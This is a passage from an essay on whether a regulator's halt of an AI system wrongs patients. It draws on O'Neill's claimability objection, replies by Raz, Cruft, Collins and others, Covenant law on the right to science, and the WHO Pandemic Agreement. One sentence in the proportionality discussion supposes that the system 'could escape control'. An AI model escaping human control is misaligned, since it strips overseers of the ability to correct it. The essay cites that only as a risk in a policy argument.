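O'Neill doubts that these duties should always be entrusted to states. Many states have persistently violated human rights, and she compares putting them in charge of everyone's rights to having foxes supervise hen houses. Others are too weak. She argues that state power was at a high point in 1966, as the colonial empires broke up, but that borders have since become more porous, and companies and other organisations have gained power that many governments struggle to control. An earlier essay, O'Neill (2004), *Global justice*, argues that taking these rights seriously requires that the parties with the duties be able to carry them out. She thinks it isn't enough to assume that states or "the international community" can do so.

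Collins gives the example of healthcare in Gaza in the mid-2010s. Hamas was the obvious body to provide it, but medical equipment had to cross borders that Israel and Egypt helped control. If none of the three could provide adequate care alone, none had a duty to ensure it, though each might have had a duty to help.

A poor country's health ministry would face a similar problem with AI. It probably couldn't build an advanced system, and it couldn't order a foreign regulator to lift a halt. It could bargain for access and train doctors to use the available tools, so its duties might be limited to that. An abusive government that distributed medical AI itself could refuse treatment to its critics and read everyone's records. When states are weak, O'Neill looks to other agents of justice, including companies, but someone would still have to show which duties a company has.

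### The burden on providers

O'Neill's argument can also count against regulation. A government that takes its second-order duties seriously will write rules for the people who supply goods and services, inspect their work and penalise their mistakes. In the 2005 article, O'Neill warns that complex controls can discourage the farmers and physicians on whom everyone else depends. A doctor who spends her afternoons documenting that she followed procedure has less time for patients and may eventually leave medicine. In the 2017 lecture, O'Neill adds that no set of rules, however long, can settle every case. People who face too many rules may conclude that compliance is hopeless and start to ignore or "game" them.

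Opponents of heavy AI regulation can fairly quote O'Neill here. Suppose a small laboratory wants to use an AI system to search for antibiotics. If it had to satisfy separate rules on AI, medical data and drug research, it might decide that the project wasn't worth the trouble. The government would then have made patients worse off with rules it wrote in the name of their rights.

But this argument about consequences gives a government a reason to keep its rules simple without showing that complicated rules wrong anyone. It also fits the delay case badly, because an order to stop for two years is simple and the developer's staff can easily understand it. The halt may well harm patients more than heavy paperwork would, but it would do so by stopping the work, not by demoralising the staff.

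O'Neill doesn't want governments to give up on regulation either. She thinks laws work only if the people who apply them are honest and competent, and that more rules can't make up for a lack of either quality. She says less about how a government should decide when it has enough rules. Morrison (2017) makes a broader complaint of this kind in *Onora O'Neill*, a review of O'Neill's book *Justice Across Boundaries*. Morrison finds her criticisms of the human rights movement incisive but objects that she offers no positive argument for improving it.

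### Needs without a right

Even if O'Neill is right that nobody had the job of supplying the patient's cure, and so nobody violated her rights by failing to supply it, the patient's illness may still have given people a reason to act. O'Neill's main complaint about starting from rights is that it hides duties that match no one's right. She explains that for Kant, rights are only one part of justice, and justice is only one part of what people ought to do.

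O'Neill defends a version of Kant's test, under which a principle fails if not everyone could act on it. A principle of injuring others fails because its victims may lose the ability to act on it. A principle of never helping anyone also fails, because people who received no help at all would not survive to act on it. Governments and companies that were wholly indifferent to the sick would therefore be acting wrongly. If an AI company spent ten years selling advertisements with a system that could have helped to find medicines, O'Neill could condemn it. She would only deny that the company owed a medicine to any particular patient.

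Feinberg and O'Neill agree that the patient's need matters and that there may be nobody with a duty to supply what she lacks. They disagree only about whether to call her position a right in any sense. The charge against the regulator depends more on whether a right in the full sense, one that somebody can violate, can exist before an institution assigns the duty. Sreenivasan's hiker didn't know who owned the land, but somebody did. O'Neill thinks an unallocated right to medicine is different, because nobody has the duty until it is allocated. Sen disagrees, arguing that imperfect duties correspond to rights just as firmly as precise ones do, so a right can exist before it is settled who must do what.

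## Whether a right can exist before anyone is assigned its duties

Many philosophers side with Sen against O'Neill, for different reasons. Some think a right comes before its duties and helps us work out who has them. Others think everybody already has the duties, so nobody needs to assign them. If either group is correct, the patient in the delay case may have had a right to medical help before any institution gave anyone the job of curing her.

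That alone wouldn't make the halt a violation. She died twenty months into it, so the halt violated her rights only if she had a right to a cure for her disease by a particular date. A right that someone organise research and care for people like her is much weaker. Her own government could respect that right throughout the halt, and she might still die.

### Rights as reasons for duties

Hohfeld treated a claim and its duty as a single relation. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, thinks that a right is the reason somebody has a duty. On his definition, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. We can therefore recognise a right before we know who has the duty. In Raz's example, we can be sure that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community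 must provide it, or whether "the community" means the town or the whole country. Settling that requires what Raz calls principles of responsibility.

Waldron, in *Rights and Human Rights*, applies this to medicine. Article 12 of the Covenant recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health and lists tasks such as preventing epidemics, but doesn't say who must carry them out. Waldron thinks the article still gives us a reason to find out who can do these things and who should normally have to. John Tasioulas also starts from interests. In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, he suggests that the right not to be tortured exists largely because torture attacks our interests in health, freedom from pain and close relationships. In *The Moral Reality of Human Rights* (2007), he quotes Thomas Nagel's statement that moral rights depend on moral justification, not political recognition.

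Raz's account helps defenders of a right to AI's benefits because it allows an old right to produce new duties, including ones nobody foresaw when the right was established. He argues that the right to take part in politics now requires governments to publish their plans before they decide, because modern bureaucracies are complex. Similarly, a right to medical care could require a hospital to use a program that reads scans, once the program is cheap and catches tumours that radiologists miss.

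But Raz doesn't think that a right can exist when nobody has any duty. On his view, someone has no right if other considerations defeat every duty that her interest might support. In the education example, either the parents or the town could get the child taught, and we are unsure only which of them must act first. For an undiscovered cure, the candidates are thousands of laboratories, companies and ministries, and none of them could promise to find it.

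Cruft (2022), in *On Rights, Human Rights, and Property*, argues that moral principles such as fairness, efficiency and proximity can allocate duties before any institution does. If a starving man collapses on your doorstep, you should feed him even if no law assigns you that duty. Cruft admits that this weakens the link between the duty and the man, because his hunger explains why somebody must feed him but not why it must be you. Your being nearby explains that, so you owe him the duty to a lesser degree than if his hunger explained both.

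In the delay case, proximity favours assigning the duty to the patient's own doctors and government. Efficiency might favour assigning it to the developer, if being able to help can create a duty to help. Neither principle clearly requires the foreign regulator to supply medicine.

Raz's definition is also deliberately ambiguous. "Holding" someone to be under a duty can mean judging that he already has it or imposing it on him. Raz thinks the British government has a moral duty to publish its plans but no legal duty under English law to do so. The legal right to political participation gives Parliament and the courts a good reason to create that legal duty, but it doesn't show that citizens already have a legal right to the information. Similarly, a right to science could give a legislature a good reason to fund research on neglected diseases without showing that officials who don't yet fund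 it are breaking the law. O'Neill could accept almost all of this.

Preda (2024) points out that, on Raz's view, we also have to weigh other people's interests before we can say that someone has a right, because those interests help determine whether anyone has a duty to her. Raz says that people have a general right to free expression but no right to libel, because the interest in reputation defeats that part of it. A general right to the benefits of science could likewise exist without including a right that this company release this system while it might cause large-scale damage. A defender who relies on Raz therefore can't assume that the patient has a right to the system and treat the danger to the public as a mere excuse for violating it.

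### One right with many duties

When O'Neill challenges others to say who has the duty, she may be assuming that each right has just one duty. In a 1989 article on conflicts between rights, Waldron described a right as producing "waves of duties". A right against torture gives everyone a duty not to torture. It also gives some officials a duty to investigate allegations and bring torturers to justice, and police trainers a duty to make torture less likely. A right to medical care could likewise give duties to the nurse who gives an injection, the ministry that buys the drug and the university that trains the nurse.

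This makes it easier to believe that the patient had some kind of right, since a party that couldn't cure her might still have had to do something. But it also makes it harder to infer from her death that the right was violated. Raz criticises the philosopher Richard Brandt for assuming that a right to something always correlates with one duty to secure it. A right to personal security gives others a duty not to assault you, but it doesn't oblige them to protect you from every accident. Similarly, the patient could die of her disease even if everyone performed every duty that came with her right to medical care.

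An undiscovered cure also differs from torture in a way that supports O'Neill's argument. The later waves of duty against torture support a first duty, not to torture, that everyone can perform today. In the patient's case, they would support a duty to give her the drug, which nobody can perform yet. The remaining duties are to fund research, train scientists and prepare hospitals. These may be serious duties, but performing them takes years of effort, and a patient can't point to the day on which a cure was due.

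A defender could add a duty on regulators not to hold up research. Waldron's scheme allows such a duty but doesn't establish it. Someone would have to show that the patient's interest in a possible cure justifies imposing that duty on a regulator who fears a disaster.

### Duties that leave room for choice

In Sen's view, anyone in a position to help secure a human right has a corresponding imperfect duty to give reasonable consideration to doing so. How much this duty requires depends on how important the right is, how much difference the person could make, and what others can be expected to do.

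Zofia Stemplowska, to whom Cruft is replying, thinks everyone has an imperfect duty to take some reasonable steps towards providing others with goods such as food, and that a person in need can pursue anyone who has taken none. If the AI company that spent ten years selling advertisements had done nothing for people in need, O'Neill could only call this wrong, but on Stemplowska's view the patient could complain to the company in her own name.

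Cruft thinks this can't be a right that people have before any institution exists. In his view, such a right must rest mainly on the good of the person who holds it. Stemplowska's duty leaves you free to spend all your effort on any of billions of people. One woman's good can't be the main reason for that duty, he argues, because you can perform it without doing anything for her. He distinguishes this from an ordinary conflict of duties. If you promise to meet a friend and then have to take a child to hospital, you have to choose between the two, but your promise was still to meet that particular friend.

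Cruft's objection depends on his own theory of rights, so someone who rejects that theory could keep Stemplowska's view. Even on that view, the patient would no longer have a complaint once the company took reasonable steps to help anyone. She would have a right only that the company not be wholly idle, which is weaker than a right to a drug for her own disease within twenty months.

### Everyone's duty, or humanity's

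Capriati (2018), in *The Universal Scope of Positive Duties Correlative to Human Rights*, argues that everyone has the duties to help people that correlate with human rights, so nobody needs to find a particular duty-bearer. Most philosophers already think that everyone has the correlative duties not to harm people. Capriati argues that duties to help serve the same function, which gives us reason to think that everyone has them too.

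Capriati replies to the obvious objection that one person's help usually makes little difference by appealing to what she calls aggregative duties. We can understand these duties properly only by looking at the combined effect of many people's acts and omissions. In one of her examples, factories pour chemicals into a river. Each chemical is harmless on its own, but the mixture is lethal, so a factory owner can't excuse himself by saying that his chemical killed nothing. Elizabeth Ashford had already argued similarly about diffuse harms, and Capriati extends the idea to benefits that only many people together can produce.

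If Capriati is right, the patient had a claim against every one of us, but it is unclear what the claim was to. Capriati assumes that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and her earlier Oxford thesis, *Human Rights* (2011), excuses people from specific actions that are prevented by constraints they cannot change. Not knowing how to cure a disease is hard to classify as such a constraint, because nobody can remove it now, but researchers might remove it in ten years or might discover that no cure is possible. So people may well have a duty to contribute to the research, though nobody yet has a duty to supply a cure.

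Capriati also distinguishes whether an outcome can be achieved at all from how likely it is. She says philosophers ask the first question when they discuss whether a right exists. This is a problem for anyone who claims a right to a cure by a certain date, because nobody knows before the research is done whether a cure by that date is possible. An AI system that made a cure more likely would not settle that question.

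Bill Wringe places the duty on humanity as a whole rather than on each person separately. *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* illustrates his argument with a drowning toddler whom two bystanders can save only by acting together. Each has a duty to start coordinating with the other, which Wringe thinks we can explain only by supposing that the pair has a duty to save the child. Likewise, humanity could have a duty to meet everyone's basic needs. Cruft defends a similar position alongside his allocation principles, and holds that humanity wrongs anyone who goes unfed in our wealthy world.

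Collins raises several objections. Humanity can't act as a state or a company can, because it has no means of making a decision. The bystanders' duties also don't need a group duty to explain them. Each bystander has a good enough reason to coordinate, because coordinating will probably save the child. And if humanity wrongs everyone who goes without, the accusation covers people who did their share or more while others did nothing. In the delay case, these would include the nurse who sat with the patient and the biologist who had spent thirty years working on the patient's disease.

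This last objection is the most damaging to the charge against the regulator. A critic who singles out the regulator from eight billion others has to say what the regulator in particular should have done, and we can't work that out from a duty that belongs to humanity. Cruft's example also gets much of its force from the words "wealthy world". Humanity already has the food it fails to share, but it can't share medicine that hasn't been discovered.

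Thomas Pogge holds that human rights are claims primarily on the coercive institutions people live under, and secondarily on those who take part in them. This leaves far fewer possible duty-bearers, but in the patient's case the duties would fall on her own country's institutions, unless someone can show that she also lives under a global order to which the foreign regulator belongs. Rettig objects that not every society has an institution capable of meeting everyone's needs.

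### How abstract a right can be

Adam Etinson questions the premise that a right must be claimable. *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that O'Neill drew her objection too narrowly. To claim a right, you need to know not only who bears the duty but also, for example, what the duty-bearer must do and under what conditions. Abstract rights leave these details open, whether they are rights to food or to freedom. Raz remarks that further argument is needed to settle whether free speech includes access to the mass media or to private premises, but nobody concludes from this that free speech is not a right.

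If a right has to be fully specified before it exists, O'Neill's objection also counts against abstract rights to liberty, which she wants to keep. But if abstract rights can exist before anyone works out the details, an abstract right to medicine may exist too. Etinson favours abstract rights and thinks they are useful as well as coherent.

A right can correlate with a duty even before anyone is assigned that duty. Jonker (2017), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, argues that duties can be as abstract as rights, so an indefinite right correlates with an equally indefinite duty. A person can then hold that a patient's right to the benefits of science correlates with a duty, while admitting that neither is precise.

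O'Neill can still reasonably reply that an abstract right against torture has some clear violations, since a guard who applies electric shocks to a prisoner violates it on any interpretation. The disputes are about borderline cases. With a right to AI's benefits, the central case is disputed too, because people who accept the right can disagree about whether anyone has to look for a cure for a particular disease, who that would be and how hard they must try. Treating both the right and its corresponding duty as abstract preserves Hohfeld's formula, but it leaves the accusation against the regulator just as abstract. Someone has to specify the duty before the accusation can apply to a particular halt and a particular patient, and the duty they specify might permit the halt.

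*The Claimability Condition* (2020), an earlier article by Rettig, defends O'Neill's conclusion but finds both her reasons and her opponents' reasons inadequate. His own reason is that rights are supposed to guide action. If a rule requires somebody to supply medicine but doesn't specify who, a chemist can't tell from it what to do. *Die normative Redundanz unspezifischer Rechte* ("The Normative Redundancy of Unspecific Rights") also sides with O'Neill against Tasioulas, and warns of an uncontrolled spread of incompatible or incredible claims to rights.

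Waldron has already answered Rettig by arguing that a right with no settled duty-bearer can guide us because it gives us a reason to find or appoint one. This seems correct, and it may be enough to show that such rights can exist. But then the right guides people to assign the duty, which a government can do before any drug exists.

### A right to have one's needs considered

Collins agrees with O'Neill that there are no human rights to goods such as food and medical care. She proposes a replacement that she thinks everyone can claim from everyone else, a right to have one's needs considered. Unlike Sen, she tries to specify exactly what this involves. Each person or organisation capable of making decisions has to:

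- think reasonably about what, if anything, it should do to help secure the good for the person who needs it;
- avoid treating that person unfairly in its thinking;
- do whatever it reasonably concludes that it should do for her.

To remove the discretion that troubles O'Neill, Collins adds rules for how the agent deliberates. The agent should look for measures that will help someone get the good, and discard any that it doesn't reasonably believe to be permissible. From the rest, it should choose the one with the highest expected value. If several tie, or if their values can't be compared, it must choose by lot. A laboratory that found malaria and the patient's disease equally promising would have to roll a die rather than follow its founder's preference. If malaria were chosen, the patient would be entitled only to a truthful explanation of the procedure.

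Collins discusses Simon Hope's objection that people who receive no help will find it empty to hear that others have fulfilled their rights. She answers that considering these people shows them a respect that arbitrary selection doesn't. Under her proposal, an agent that decides it ought to help also owes that help to the people who would benefit, and they can demand it.

Rettig rejects the proposal for three reasons. First, billions of people lack the time, education or information to do the research it requires. Second, most of us think a right to food should entitle people to assistance, but Collins's right entitles them only to a procedure. Third, we can't tell whether other people deliberated fairly, because we can't see into their minds. Collins anticipates this last objection with the example of a detective who searches your home without good reason and leaves no trace. He has violated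 your privacy even if you never find out. Rettig replies that we at least know what such a detective must not do, so we know what to look for.

His objections are good against a duty on all of humanity, but they are weaker against a regulator. An agency has staff, time and expert advice. It can keep minutes and publish reasons, and a court or a journalist can check whether those reasons mention patients. So even if Collins is wrong about what ordinary people owe each other, something like the right she describes could still hold against public bodies.

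In the delay case, somebody can violate this right, so it gives the patient a complaint that Feinberg's weaker claims could not. If the regulator never considered the sick people the system might help, it wronged them. It may also have wronged the foreigners among them by giving them less weight than its own citizens, but that depends on how much nationality matters morally, and Collins deliberately leaves such disputes open.

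But her rules don't favour release, because an agent that is unsure whether a measure would be wrong has to discard it. If the regulator had serious doubts about whether releasing the system would wrongly endanger the public, it had to set release aside and look for something safer, such as supervised access for medical researchers. If it concluded that such access would help and would be safe, but then neglected to grant it, patients whom the access would have helped could fairly say that the regulator violated their rights. They could even date the violation to the day the regulator should have acted. Their complaint would still be about access to a research tool, not about whether the researchers then found a cure.

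### Food and undiscovered cures

Most of the philosophers who reply to O'Neill have food, shelter or schooling in mind. These goods exist, and people know how to provide more of them. When a family is starving and a warehouse nearby is full of grain, the question is who must move the grain and who must pay. The family also needs to eat this week, a deadline somebody can usually meet. If Raz or Capriati is correct that a right can exist before anyone is assigned its duties, a right to enough food by Friday is quite plausible.

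The arguments for a right to food apply fairly well to some of AI's benefits. For example, the maker of a program that reads medical scans can copy it for any clinic that lacks it. The arguments carry over to this program as long as patients need it badly enough and someone can afford to install and maintain it.

Extra effort doesn't reliably produce an undiscovered cure. A thousand people who each give a village a bag of rice provide a thousand bags, but if each pays for a day of research instead, the result may be a drug, a promising failure or nothing of use. AI could considerably improve the odds of a discovery, but no one could owe the cure by a fixed date, because finding it would still be uncertain.

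Kahn's *Beyond Claim-Rights* (2020) offers an account of human rights that suits goods which take a long time to secure. To call something a human right, in her view, is to say that it matters enough for governments to give it priority and for everyone else to make considerable efforts towards a society that guarantees it to all. She does not treat human rights as claims in Hohfeld's sense. She limits them to what existing people and organisations can reasonably be expected to achieve together in the medium term. A health service for everyone could fall within that limit, and so might a cure for a particular disease if scientists are close enough to finding one.

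Kahn's account avoids the allocation problem by cutting the direct tie between the right and a duty to the person who holds it. The patient could say that her society had fallen short of a human rights standard, but she couldn't infer from this alone that anyone had wronged her in particular. Establishing that kind of wrong was the reason for appealing to rights instead of counting harms. Da Silva (2024), in *In defense of claim-rights*, defends the older model against Kahn and other critics, arguing that claims tied to directed duties are distinctive and worth singling out. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, also sees some reason not to call every weighty consideration about an individual a human right.

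A defender of the charge might give up the fixed date and say instead that the patient had a right to research at a reasonable pace. This is a better claim, since a government can control how much it spends and how many trials it permits. But it requires a standard for what pace is reasonable, and a standard that ignored danger would be hard to justify. The claim would also make delays other than the halt relevant. If nobody had funded work on her disease for thirty years, that might have harmed her far more than the twenty-month halt did.

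The case changes once researchers have discovered a cure. Raz mentions scientists who have a duty to preserve a rare plant because it is the only source of a medicine for a fatal disease. They know the plant provides a medicine, whereas the regulator in the delay case halted a system that might or might not have led to a cure. If the system had already identified a drug that worked, and the regulator had locked away the formula too, the patient would have been in a position much closer to that of the women who died while the Chamberlens kept their forceps secret.

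## What states owe under the human right to science

Under international human rights law, states owe people the benefits of science. Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires every state that joins to take steps towards realising the rights in it, including the right to science. In the delay case, the patient's own government therefore has a duty to her if her country has joined, so she doesn't have to search thousands of laboratories and companies for someone who does. It is less clear how much that government owes her, and whether the government that halted the AI system owes her anything.

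### Which states the Covenant binds

More than 170 states have joined the Covenant. China ratified it in 2001, and the United Kingdom and France are also parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, because the Senate did not give the required consent. Signing commits the United States at most to not undermining the treaty while it decides whether to join. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so whether a halt could breach the Covenant depends first on which of the two ordered it.

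Some lawyers think the United States has a duty anyway. Plozza (2026), in *The Human Right to Science*, holds that the rights in the Universal Declaration have become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. But lawyers disagree about how much of the Declaration has that status, and the case is much stronger for the ban on torture than for the right to science.

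China has a clear duty under the treaty, but patients there have little means of enforcing it internationally. A separate protocol lets individuals complain to the UN committee that oversees the Covenant, but only about states that have joined the protocol. Neither China nor the United States has joined.

### What a state must do now, and what it may do later

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) is the main guide to what Article 2(1) means for science. It isn't binding in the way the treaty is, though lawyers generally treat it as an authoritative interpretation. The Committee wrote it partly because governments were neglecting science, which it described as one of the areas to which states give least attention in their reports on the Covenant.

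Article 2(1) of the Covenant lets a state realise the rights "progressively", but the Committee says the state must take its first steps immediately or within a reasonably short period, and that these steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". The state must also use the maximum of its available resources. A state that can afford ten cancer clinics doesn't breach the Covenant by failing to build a hundred, but it probably does if it builds none and can't account for the money.

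Some duties apply at once. Even a very poor state must not discriminate in who gets the benefits of science. There is also a strong presumption against what the Committee calls retrogressive measures, which leave people with less than they had. Its examples include closing programmes that science needs in order to develop and changing laws in ways that reduce international collaboration.

The halt in the delay case does not seem retrogressive, though opponents of a slowdown might call it that. Nobody outside the company had used the system, so the order left patients no worse off than before. The term would better fit an order to withdraw a program that hospitals already used to read scans. A state that gave such an order would have to show that it was necessary and proportionate, and lift it once it was no longer needed.

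The Committee also lists twelve core obligations, which a state must treat as priorities. Under the two that bear directly on medicine, a state must ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health, and it must prioritize public funding for research where the need for progress is greatest. A state that fails to meet a core obligation must show that it made every reasonable effort, so a patient doesn't have to prove that the government had the money.

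### Respecting, protecting and fulfilling

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties under each right into three kinds. To respect the right to science, a state must not interfere with people's enjoyment of it, for example by arbitrarily restricting the internet or obstructing scientists who want to work with colleagues abroad. To protect it, the state must stop others from interfering, as a laboratory would if it tested a drug on people without their consent. To fulfil it, the state must spend money, pass laws and help people obtain what science has produced.

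Someone who blames the regulator for the patient's death is relying mainly on the duty to respect, while someone who says that nobody looked for a cure is relying on the duty to fulfil. A government that funds research well could still break the duty to respect by banning a harmless experiment.

The Committee counts regulation and certification as part of the quality of science that people are entitled to. It also says that states must adopt policies on AI and other new technologies that expand the benefits while reducing the risks. A state that approved every AI system without scrutiny would therefore also fail in its duties under the right to science, apart from any further duty to protect people from harm.

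### When a state may limit the right

Article 4 of the Covenant permits states to limit the rights in it only if the limit has a basis in law, is compatible with the nature of the right, and has the sole purpose of promoting "the general welfare in a democratic society". Mikel Mancisidor, a former member of the Committee, calls limits on the right to science "perhaps especially delicate" in Global Campus of Human Rights' *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25*.

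The Committee interprets these conditions as requiring proportionality. If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burden that measure places on people's enjoyment of the right should not outweigh its benefit. Limits must also leave the core obligations intact.

Suppose a second patient with the same disease lives in the country that ordered the halt, and that this country is a party to the Covenant. The halt limits her right, if at all, by delaying research that might help her. Its purpose is to prevent large-scale damage, which is a matter of general welfare. It has a basis in law if a statute gives the agency power to stop dangerous systems, but not if a minister gave the order informally, without any such power. Proportionality is harder to judge. If the regulator could have given medical researchers supervised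 access without much danger, a total halt was more restrictive than necessary. If access itself was dangerous, because someone could copy the system or the system could escape control, the halt may have been the least restrictive measure that would work.

How strongly a state must justify a restriction also depends on what it restricts. The Committee readily accepts limits on applications when they guarantee the safety and quality of products, but it places "a strict burden of justification" on any limit on the content of research. A ban on selling access to a finished AI system is more like a limit on an application, while a ban on training or studying such systems at all is much closer to a limit on research. A state would therefore need stronger evidence to defend a ban on training or study.

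The Committee gives drug control as an example of a safety rule that went too far. International conventions class some substances as harmful and without medical value, which has impeded research on them. Yet there is credible evidence that cannabis, for example, helps with certain epilepsies. The Committee asks states to revise their drug policies regularly, though not to abandon drug control. By the same reasoning, a halt on an AI system could be lawful in its first month but become unlawful by its eighteenth if new tests had shown that the system was safe and the regulator hadn't looked at them.

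Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a restriction that delays a benefit violates the right to science only if it fails the article's test for limits on rights, so the delay alone doesn't show that a regulator has violated the right. A regulator can fail the test, however, if it can't explain why a milder measure would not have been enough.

### What the patient's own state owes her

The Committee says that states "have a duty" to make available to everyone the best available applications of science that are necessary for the highest attainable standard of health, within the limits of their resources. It uses weaker language about treatments that haven't been discovered yet, saying only that states "should" promote research to create new medical applications and make them affordable. It suggests public funding and "market entry rewards", which pay a company for a successful drug separately from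 its sales.

So in law, too, the patient's government owed her an effort rather than a cure, and could divide that effort among many diseases. The priority given to research where need is greatest may even have weakened her claim. If three hundred people in her country had her disease and thirty thousand had tuberculosis, a ministry that spent its small research budget on tuberculosis could say it had done what the Committee asked. She would have a better complaint if the ministry had funded no medical research, or had chosen its projects to please donors.

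A poor state may have almost no research budget. The Committee expects such a state to seek help abroad, so during the halt the patient's government might have asked the developer's country to let its doctors use the system under supervision. If it never asked, it may have failed her in a small way, though she would probably have died anyway.

Her government's duties would become much more definite once a drug existed. It might have to buy the drug or issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. The Committee tells states to use such licences when necessary to secure access to essential medicines. It also says that courts can enforce the right to science, and that people need remedies for what a state fails to do as well as for what it does. Plozza also argues that the right is fully enforceable in court. Still,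 a judge probably couldn't order a ministry to discover a drug.

### What a foreign state owes her

The halt came from another country's government. In its comment's chapter on international cooperation, the Committee says that rich states should support science in poor ones and that states should share the benefits of science with the international community. This might seem to imply that a state that withholds an AI system from the world is in breach.

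In *International cooperation under the human right to science*, Achermann and Besson (2023) find the duty to cooperate indeterminate in three respects. First, it is unclear whether the duty legally binds states, because the Committee announces a "reinforced duty" but then writes "should" almost throughout. Second, the duty's content is vague. For example, the Committee says that people in developing countries should have "adequate" access to research results without saying what would be adequate. Third, it is unclear who has the duty, because the Committee divides states crudely into developed and developing and doesn't explain how the duty might bind international organisations or companies.

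Achermann and Besson distinguish what a state owes to people from what it owes to other states. A state has human rights duties to people under its jurisdiction, meaning those over whom it has effective control. These are normally the people on its territory, but they can include people elsewhere, such as prisoners in a camp it runs abroad. Towards everyone else, a state has only what Achermann and Besson call responsibilities, including helping other states carry out their own duties. It owes these to the other states, not to the individuals who might benefit.

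The regulator controls the AI system but not a patient in a hospital two thousand miles away. On this account, that patient would have no claim herself, though her government could perhaps complain that the regulating state had refused reasonable cooperation. The second patient, who lived under the regulator's jurisdiction, would have a claim and could insist on the Article 4 test.

Existing law gives the foreign patient's claim against the regulating state little support. This may seem arbitrary, since the two women have the same disease and the same halt affects both. The Committee does forbid states to interfere with the right "directly or indirectly" and recognises some obligations beyond a state's borders, but those obligations concern patent rules, votes in international organisations and the conduct of multinational companies. It asks states to regulate such companies more closely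 so that they respect the right abroad, and does not mention a duty to let them release a product. If every indirect effect on foreigners counted as interference, a parliament that cut its cancer research budget would violate the rights of cancer patients everywhere.

### Duties that states owe together

Samantha Besson proposed in 2015 that states owe the duties of the right to science collectively, and she and Achermann restate the proposal. The argument is that science is a public good of universal scope, because people everywhere build on the same knowledge and the threats to it cross borders. No state can secure such a good for its people by itself, so states have to specify and divide their duties together, which also makes each state's burden fairer. Each state still has its own duties to the people under its jurisdiction.

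A duty that falls on states is more practical than one that falls on humanity, because states can meet, vote and set up an organisation. In 2009, a meeting of experts under UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, said that states' duties include establishing institutions to develop and spread science. Achermann and Besson criticise the Committee for omitting this duty. Such institutions could decide which state does what, which is the allocation O'Neill requires.

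But a collective duty does not by itself require a regulator to lift a halt. If states must decide together how to share AI's benefits, they presumably must also decide together how to manage its risks, and they might jointly decide on a halt.

Besson had also suggested that the right is hard to allocate because science has no boundaries, while human rights bind particular states to particular people. Plozza rejects this explanation and attributes the difficulty to the number and variety of actors in science. Besides states, she lists public universities and funding bodies, international organisations such as the World Trade Organization, and private actors including companies, publishers, foundations and individual researchers. Any of them can help or obstruct a patient, but only states are parties to the Covenant.

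Plozza's approach is useful because the law of state responsibility settles some of these cases. If a public research institute exercises government authority, its acts count as the state's own. The same can be true of a private company that acts under the state's direction or control. So a government that took over and ran an AI laboratory could not treat the laboratory's refusal to share a medical tool as a private business decision. The right to science applies to ordinary private developers mainly through the state's duty to regulate them. Non-binding standards, such as the UN's guiding principles for business, address the companies directly.

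A list of actors still doesn't establish which of them must do what. Even if Plozza is right about why people have had trouble finding the duty-bearers, the patient would learn from Plozza's list only whom she might ask. The disagreement with Besson is perhaps smaller than it looks, since on either explanation an institution would still have to divide the work among the actors.

### A fixed share of the vaccines

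States have come close to doing that for one class of goods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines. In response, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated a Pandemic Agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a newsletter from Geneva, developing countries particularly wanted manufacturers to commit to a fixed share of their production.

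Under Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO 2025), each "participating manufacturer" must give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease during a pandemic emergency, with a target of 20 percent of what it is producing at the time. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's nature and capacity. A company making a million doses a week would aim to provide 200,000, at least 100,000 of them free. The products must go where the risk and need are greatest, with particular attention to developing countries.

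The same article gives companies a reason to take part. It sets up a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which manufacturers need to design vaccines, and manufacturers share the resulting products. Under this provision, a manufacturer has a duty to share only if it has signed a binding contract with WHO.

Critics think the Agreement is weak outside the planned annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that takes the side of developing countries, complains that it relies heavily on voluntary commitments there. For example, the article on technology transfer, which was the last point of contention in the negotiations, refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse to share its methods.

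Even the vaccine share is not yet in force. Article 12 leaves the details to the annex. Under the resolution adopting the Agreement (WHO 2025), states cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. After that, 60 states must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. The United States will not be bound, because it was leaving WHO, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

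Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival plans under discussion in July, one from African states and one from the European Union. Both provide for binding contracts, but they differ over where samples and data should be kept and when their users should start to owe benefits. States also disagree about whether the annex should include standard contracts, which more than 80 countries had proposed by December 2025. The alternative is an annex that sets only minimum requirements and leaves WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer separately.

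Regional groups of developing countries again demanded binding contracts in September (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, notes that delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. In November, after two weeks of talks, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefit-sharing (News.at 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). The target for adoption is May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

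As of December 2026, no manufacturer yet owes anyone a dose under the Agreement. States decided in 2021 to start negotiating and still haven't finished, even though vaccines are easier to allocate than most benefits of science, because companies know how to make them and doses are easy to count.

### What an agreement on AI would have to specify

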